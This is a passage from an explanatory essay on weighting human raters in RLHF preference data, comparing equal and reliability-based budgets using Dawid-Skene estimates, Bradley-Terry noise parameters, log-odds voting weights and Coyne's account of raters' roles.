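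The choice between the two standards depends on why raters get a say. If they earn it through paid labelling work, proportional budgets make sense. But a rater's volume may depend mostly on their free time and how many tasks the platform offers them, and neither seems a good reason to give them more power over a model that many other people will use. If raters have authority as representatives of the public, in Coyne's sense, equal budgets are the better default. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that pooled training already distributes influence implicitly, through who enters the labelling pool.

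## Should expert or reliable raters get larger budgets?

A developer who weights all raters equally gives careless raters as much influence as careful ones. Giving better raters larger budgets could correct this, but it requires a measure of how good each rater is. Most such measures depend on how often a rater agrees with the others, so a careful rater who wants something different can score poorly.

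### Estimating a rater's reliability

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method for estimating how often observers make mistakes when nobody knows the right answers in 1979. The method first estimates the true label of each item from the votes. It then calculates how often each rater matches those estimates, gives more weight to the raters who match them often, and estimates the labels again. These steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

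*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* applied this method to the helpfulness judgments in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It assumes that each pair has a hidden true preference $t$, which can be response A, response B or a tie. For each rater $j$, it estimates the probability $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ of giving label $k$ when the truth is $t$. The reliability score is the average chance of a match:

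$$q_j = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(C^{(j)}_{AA} + C^{(j)}_{\text{tie},\text{tie}} + C^{(j)}_{BB}\big).$$

MultiPref's raters averaged 0.646, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. The scores for the six annotation positions in HelpSteer2, which stand in for its missing rater IDs, ranged from 0.479 to 0.699.

The MultiPref average of 0.646 depends on how often raters answer "tie", so it doesn't mean they were right 65 percent of the time. A rater who always spots the better response but never answers "tie" would score 0.67, and one who always answers "tie" would score 0.33. In HelpSteer2, raters scored each response separately and the method took the difference as their preference, so some of the spread may come from how people use the rating scale. One of the six positions had noticeably smaller score differences than the rest, which would produce more ties.

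MultiPref's lowest scores, those below 0.4, came mainly from raters who supplied few labels. Budgets proportional to these scores would therefore penalise people for supplying little data, regardless of how well they judged.

Another approach adds a noise parameter $\beta_i$ for each rater to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P_i(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta_i\,[r(x,y) - r(x,y')]\big).$$

Suppose one response scores two points higher than the other. A rater with $\beta = 1$ picks it 88 percent of the time, one with $\beta = 0.5$ picks it 73 percent, and one with $\beta = 0$ picks at random. A rater with $\beta = -1$ picks it 12 percent of the time, as if answering backwards. Mistakes are more likely on close pairs, which seems realistic.

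*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the scores and the noise parameters together, without using questions with known answers. The method still worked well in experiments where many raters clicked at random or gave wrong answers on purpose.

However, comparisons alone can't fully determine these parameters, because doubling every score and halving every $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that identifying $\beta$ requires a known reward function for calibration. Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by convention, which is enough to compare raters with one another.

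The sign is a more serious problem. Reversing the sign of every score and every $\beta$ also leaves the probabilities unchanged, an ambiguity that *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) traces to earlier work on such models. The same data could therefore come from eight reliable raters and two who answer backwards, or from two reliable raters and eight who answer backwards. Choosing between these explanations requires assuming that most raters are right.

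A single $\beta$ per rater may also be too coarse. Liu and colleagues point out that the same person can be very reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less reliable on others. We learn little about a chemist's judgment of poems from their $\beta$ for chemistry questions.

Shrinkage helps with raters who have few labels by blending each rater's own estimate with the average for all raters. The weight on a rater's own estimate is $n/(n+k)$, where $n$ is their number of labels, the same formula as in the gradual cap on prolific raters. Suppose the average rater matches the estimated truth on 75 percent of pairs and $k = 20$. Someone who matched it on two pairs out of five would move from 40 to 68 percent, while someone who matched it on 80 out of 200 would move only to 43 percent.

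Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used shrinkage to correct for differences in how 1,394 PRISM participants used a 0-to-100 rating scale. Some people rate everything generously, and some use only a narrow part of the scale. Individual corrections with shrinkage reduced the error in predicting ratings by 8.58 percent compared with one correction for everybody, while individual corrections without shrinkage reduced it by 7.02 percent.

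This corrects the scale of a rater's scores, not the rater's accuracy. Stretching or shifting someone's ratings doesn't change which response they prefer, and the reward model predicted preferences correctly in 68.34 percent of pairs both before and after the correction. A generous rater and a strict one may have identical preferences, so the correction is no reason to change either one's budget.

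*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating people's reliability is particularly harmful when inferring what they want. A cautious developer might therefore trust an unfamiliar rater less. This protects the scores but also reduces the influence of new raters who may be careful.

### What reweighting gains

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* used its estimates to decide which response in each pair was better, and gave contested pairs less weight in training. It trained chatbots directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In one test, AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares a chatbot's answers with a reference model's. When the open model Llama-3-8B was trained on MultiPref, its length-adjusted win rate was 35.6 percent with a standard training method and 38.3 percent with the paper's method.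 Across two datasets, two base models and three training methods, 32 of 36 results improved, and the other four fell by about one percentage point or less.

*RE-PO* also estimates each rater's reliability during training. On MultiPref, it raised the same measure from 36.7 to 41.1 percent for a Llama model and from 28.8 to 31.8 percent for a Mistral model. The gains remained when a different language model did the judging.

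These results are encouraging but are weak evidence for giving reliable raters more power. *RE-PO* made similar gains on data without rater IDs, where it treated all the labels as coming from one person. There, the Mistral model improved from 28.5 to 35.5 percent. Much of the benefit may therefore come from discounting doubtful labels, which doesn't require knowing who supplied them.

Some of the gain may also come from leaving contested pairs out of training. Simple voting classed 12 percent of MultiPref's pairs as ties, while the reliability estimates raised that to 29 percent, and the method dropped these ties. They may include many of the pairs that matter most for judging whose preferences a model reflects. A higher win rate also shows only that a language model rated the chatbot's answers higher on average, which could happen even if the answers fit some raters' preferences less well.

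There is even less evidence about experts. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that each MultiPref pair has two labels from ordinary crowdworkers and two from experts, who have a graduate degree in the relevant field. Agreement between raters can't show which group is better, because if both experts prefer one response and both crowdworkers prefer the other, the vote is tied. A fair comparison would need an outside standard, such as technical prompts with verified answers. The published reliability figures for MultiPref describe all 227 raters together, so they can't be used to decide how much larger an expert's budget should be.

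### The same rater can give different answers

A reliability score treats reliability as a stable trait, but people's answers can change with the wording of a question or from one occasion to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for PRISM participants who had rated exactly the same exchange more than once. One participant rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions, and it's hard to see what preference those ratings could express.

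Other changes are easier to understand. When asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, a chatbot gave a neutral answer, which one participant rated 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and perhaps the participant noticed a different side each time. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 identical exchanges whose ratings differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as cases where the rater had no real preference and 14 as cases where the rater had formed one on the spot.

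They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different words. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7 percent of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Raters in the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so giving consistent raters larger budgets would shift power towards people who consider more content harmful. Part of this difference could be an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

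Nor could a developer easily identify inconsistent raters in advance. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency.

Working conditions might matter too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that stress could change what raters reward, for example by making them favour immediate emotional validation. It cites strain among content moderators, who do related work, but has no direct evidence from preference raters. If the effect exists, everyone working under the same conditions could share it. Suppose 20 percent of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of response. Raters overall would then choose that kind 3 percentage points more often, however many raters there are. The strained raters would also tend to agree with one another, so their shared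 shift could raise their reliability scores if those scores are based on agreement.

### Weighting judges of a factual question

When a question has a right answer, there is a clear case for unequal weights. Suppose raters judge which of two responses is correct, both are equally likely to be correct beforehand, and the raters' mistakes are independent. If rater $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, their vote multiplies the odds in favour of their answer by $p_i/(1-p_i)$. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the best rule is a weighted vote with weights

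$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this result in 1982, and Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman in 1984.

A rater who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.197, and one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.405. Five of the less accurate raters have a combined weight of 2.027, so the accurate rater outweighs five of them but not six. If all five disagree with the accurate rater, the odds are $9/1.5^5 \approx 1.19$ to 1 that the accurate rater is right, a probability of 54 percent.

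With these six people, the weighted rule always follows the best rater and is right 90 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a simple majority vote with ties broken at random.

The noise parameter $\beta$ has the same role. If the better response leads by $\Delta$ points, a rater's log-odds of choosing it are exactly $\beta_i\Delta$. The best weights on any pair are therefore proportional to the raters' $\beta_i$.

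All of this assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If five raters learned the same error from the same training manual, their five votes contain no more information than one. Even a modest correlation can matter a lot. In an example from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1. They provide only as much information about the average as 48 independent raters.

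Log-odds weights can also be negative. A rater who is right only 40 percent of the time gets a weight of −0.405, so their vote counts as evidence for the other answer. A budget can't go below zero, so a price system can ignore a rater who is usually wrong but can't use their votes as evidence in this way. This loses information on questions of fact, but it is a useful safeguard on matters of taste, where a negative weight would count an honest dissenter's vote against the answer they prefer.

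A deeper problem with using budgets for factual questions is that they can split the verdicts between two sides even when one side is more likely to be right on every pair. Suppose we give the six raters budgets equal to their log-odds weights and look at 100 pairs on which the five less accurate raters all disagree with the accurate one. The accurate rater has 52 percent of the money, so the only priceable split gives that rater 52 verdicts and the other five 48. We would expect about 50 of the 100 verdicts to be correct, compared with 54 if the accurate rater decided every pair.

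The weights are right, but the verdicts shouldn't be divided in proportion to them, because being somewhat likely to be right doesn't entitle a rater to a share of the verdicts. With equal budgets, even a reward model that gets every fact right could fail the test if a group of raters shares a misconception that affects many pairs. Scattered mistakes do much less damage, since each rater still agrees with plenty of correct verdicts that they can help pay for. An auditor who wants to know whether a reward model favours true answers should check its verdicts against the facts.

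### What are the raters for?

Whether unequal budgets are fair depends on why the developer asked people to rate responses. Coyne argues that the rater's role should determine how developers choose raters, what they ask them, and how they check and combine the answers. Coyne doesn't discuss virtual budgets, but each role suggests a way to set them.

| Raters' role | Coyne's example | Who should rate | Suitable budgets |
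|---|---|---|---|
| Extension: apply the designers' judgment to new cases | excited or neutral tone | people who choose as the designers would | whatever the designers decide |
| Evidence about facts | correct dose of a medicine | people likely to know | weights based on accuracy, without proportional shares |
| Evidence about a community's views | whether repeating offensive song lyrics is offensive | usually a representative sample | equal for each person represented |
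| Authority: decide on the public's behalf | whether to take a stance on a disputed election | a random, representative sample | equal |

If raters extend the designers' judgment, the designers may give them any budget, including zero. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose developers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. The developers tested prospective raters partly on how often those raters agreed with the researchers. Comparing such a model's verdicts with the designers' own choices would be a simpler way to audit it than setting up a price system.

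Evidence about a community's views is different from evidence about facts. To learn how many people in a community find a joke offensive, a developer needs a sample of that community, and a sensitive or well-educated rater shouldn't count for more. Coyne allows that a rater who is unusually good at judging what others think could deserve extra weight, but only if a survey or another outside check confirms that ability.

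The strongest case for equal budgets rests on the raters' authority. Coyne compares the raters to a "mini-legislature". Their decisions count because of whom they represent, even if the developer disagrees. For this to hold, the raters must be a random or representative sample, and the developer must agree to be bound by the result. One rater acting alone has no such authority, and expertise doesn't provide it.

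Coyne leaves open how a group with authority should combine its votes. Majority rule is the natural starting point, particularly when people vote on many issues and those who lose one vote have chances to win others. A price system can show whether they had those chances. If a united minority lost every disputed verdict in a long audit, the usual defence of majority rule is much weaker.

#### Why expertise matters less for questions of value

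Suppose two accurate replies to a grieving user differ only in how directly they discuss death. A doctor may know more about how patients react to each style, but the developer can share that evidence with all the raters before they choose. Having this knowledge doesn't make the doctor's own taste more important than anybody else's.

Some preferences rest on false beliefs, which is an objection to giving every rater an equal budget. For example, a rater may prefer a reply because it recommends a treatment that doesn't work. Judging that pair of replies involves a factual question as well as a question of value, so the best remedy is to correct the mistake or leave the pair out of an audit of values. Cutting the rater's budget everywhere would also reduce their say over tone, religion and politics, where they may have made no mistake.

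Raters who click at random are a harder problem for equal budgets. Suppose three raters always oppose a fourth on 100 pairs. With equal budgets, the only priceable split gives the three 75 verdicts and the fourth 25. If we add a fifth rater who clicks at random and agrees with half of each side's wins, any split that gives the fourth rater between 20 and 40 verdicts is priceable, because the fifth rater's money can help pay for either side's wins. Since one such rater makes the test much less informative, it makes sense to remove random clickers before the audit.

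#### Equal budgets for an unequal sample

Equal budgets are fair to the public only if the raters resemble the public. Suppose a group makes up 20 percent of a chatbot's users but only five of its 100 raters. Equal budgets give the group 5 percent of the money. The auditor could correct this by raising the budget of each of those five raters from 1 to 4 and cutting everyone else's to about 0.84. The group would then have 20 percent of the money, so every user would be represented by an equal share.

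This correction still leaves five people representing a fifth of the users, so one person with unusual tastes could control 4 percent of the money. Recruiting more people from the group would be better. Reweighting also doesn't determine whether the raters should represent the chatbot's users or the wider public, so the developer has to decide that separately.

Coyne distinguishes a representative group of raters from a diverse one. Raters should match a community's makeup if the aim is to find out what it thinks, but including people in many different situations may matter more for finding out what could go wrong, since those who face a harm are often best placed to recognise it. A single wheelchair user might notice a dangerous travel recommendation that 50 other raters missed. That is a reason to recruit the wheelchair user and act on the warning, but not to give them a larger budget on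 unrelated questions.

### Splitting annotation by dimension

Most prompts involve both facts and values, so Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and treating each according to the raters' role. Experts could judge accuracy, a representative group could judge offensiveness, and the company could choose the tone. MultiPref's raters already judge truthfulness and harmlessness separately from helpfulness, which is part of what Coyne recommends.

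This would improve on a single reliability score. The MultiPref and HelpSteer2 estimates use only helpfulness, which Coyne describes as a mixture of qualities such as correctness, complexity and verbosity. A rater could be excellent at spotting errors and still get a low score because they prefer short answers. With separate dimensions, a developer could trust that rater's factual judgments more without changing their influence over length.

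Real disagreements are hard to divide so neatly because a single disagreement can have several causes. *Diverging Preferences* classified the causes in samples of disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Verbosity was a cause in 38 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, while errors were a cause in 14 and 24 percent. In each dataset, the percentages for all causes add up to about 160, so a disputed pair had about 1.6 causes on average.

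A reward model also gives only one verdict for each pair of answers. If it scores a friendly answer with a small mistake higher than a curt but correct one, that verdict reflects a trade-off between warmth and accuracy. Separate ballots show what the raters thought about each quality, but not which quality should have decided the verdict.

Coyne acknowledges that someone still has to decide how much each dimension counts, and suggests asking again whether that decision calls for extension, evidence or authority. This will often be a question of value. Experts can say how serious a mistake is, but they have no special standing to decide how much friendliness makes up for a trivial one. Dividing the task therefore settles the clear cases and leaves the trade-offs to whoever has authority over them.

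An auditor can separate taste from accuracy by choosing pairs of answers that differ in only one respect. Two accurate answers of different lengths would test whose taste prevails, and two answers of similar length and tone that differ in accuracy would test accuracy. The auditor could apply equal budgets to the taste pairs and report accuracy separately. Pairs that mix the two could form a third group, with equal budgets if the raters have authority over the trade-off.

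### When honest disagreement counts as error

Reliability scores based on agreement don't distinguish careless raters from raters who want something different. Suppose ten raters are equally careful, and each label has a 5 percent chance of being a slip. On 70 percent of pairs, all ten have the same preference. On the other 30 percent, six prefer one response and four prefer the other.

The Dawid-Skene method would start by treating the majority's choice on disputed pairs as more likely to be correct. The majority's six raters would then look slightly more accurate and get more weight, which would make their choices look even more likely to be correct. When the estimates settle, the majority's raters appear to be right 95 percent of the time, since their only errors are slips, while the minority's raters appear to be right only 68 percent of the time.

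With log-odds weights, each member of the majority would have a budget of 2.94 and each member of the minority 0.75. The minority makes up 40 percent of the raters but would hold only 15 percent of the total budget. In an audit of 30 disputed pairs, it would be entitled to four verdicts, compared with 12 under equal budgets. A reward model that neglected the minority could then pass the audit because the same disagreement had already reduced the minority's budgets.

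*Diverging Preferences* suggests this problem is serious in practice. Raters disagreed over which response was better on about 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences. On 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least two raters significantly preferred opposite responses. More than 75 percent of the disagreements involved factors such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear prompt. On disputed pairs, a reliability score may therefore measure shared taste more than accuracy.

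*RE-PO* has a different version of the same problem, because it judges raters by the model that it is training. If the model currently gives a rater's choice a probability of $p$, and the rater's estimated reliability is $\eta$, the method calculates the chance that the label is correct as

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}.$$

The rater's new reliability is based on the average $w$ of their labels. For a rater with $\eta = 0.9$, a choice that the model gives a 20 percent probability has a $w$ of 0.69. A choice that it gives a 5 percent probability has a $w$ of 0.32, and training then moves the model mainly towards the response the rater rejected.

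The method catches real mistakes. In one example, a prompt asked for a single number, but the recorded preference was for a response that went on to answer a string of unrelated questions. *RE-PO* gave that label less than a 4 percent chance of being correct. *RE-PO* also proves that its estimates reach each rater's true reliability if the model already matches the true preferences. A good model may come close to this on factual questions, but when raters have conflicting values, there may be no single set of true preferences to match.

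#### Asking the same question twice

One way to avoid this circularity is to show raters the same pairs twice and compare each rater's two answers. In the ten-rater example, raters on both sides would give the same answer twice on about 90 percent of pairs, so the minority would lose no budget.

Repeated questions also let us estimate how often a rater slips, if we assume that the rater follows a stable preference with probability $p$ and that slips are independent. The rater then repeats a choice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their choices 68 percent of the time, which corresponds to $p = 0.8$. That is noisy, but well above the $p = 0.5$ of random clicking.

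Consistency doesn't guarantee good judgment, though. A rater who always clicks the left-hand response, or always picks the longer one without reading either, could score perfectly. Ghafouri and colleagues add that a rater can misunderstand "helpful" in the same way every time. Repeated questions are unfair to raters who are nearly indifferent, since they may have good reason to choose differently on another day. Pairs with a clear difference in quality would reduce this problem.

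#### Questions with known answers

Developers can also include questions whose answers they already know. This works well for facts, but it takes time and money, and Shejole and colleagues note that suitable questions often don't exist. Short tests also give imprecise weights. If a rater who is right 80 percent of the time answers 20 questions, the standard error of their measured accuracy is about 9 percentage points, so log-odds weights within one standard error range from 0.9 to 2.1. Testing all 227 MultiPref raters this way would take 4,540 extra judgments.

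On questions of value, the "known answer" is usually the designers' opinion, so these tests suit only raters whose role is to extend the designers' judgment. A developer that removes the people who disagree with it can't credibly claim to have consulted a representative group.

A safer use of both checks is to screen out people who aren't doing the task at all. For example, a developer could ask raters to choose between a sensible answer and gibberish, and repeat a few clear pairs later. Everyone who passed would get the same budget, so small and uncertain differences in test scores wouldn't become differences in power. Screening won't catch everything, as Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings even among people who passed attention checks.

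The auditor can also look at which raters agree with one another. In the ten-rater example, two raters on the same side agree on about 90 percent of pairs, and two on opposite sides agree on about 66 percent. A random clicker would agree with everybody about half the time. If four "unreliable" raters consistently agree with one another, that is good evidence that they share a preference, although they could also share a misconception or the same bad instructions. A lone dissenter has no such group, so asking them the same questions again may be the best way to show that their preference is real.
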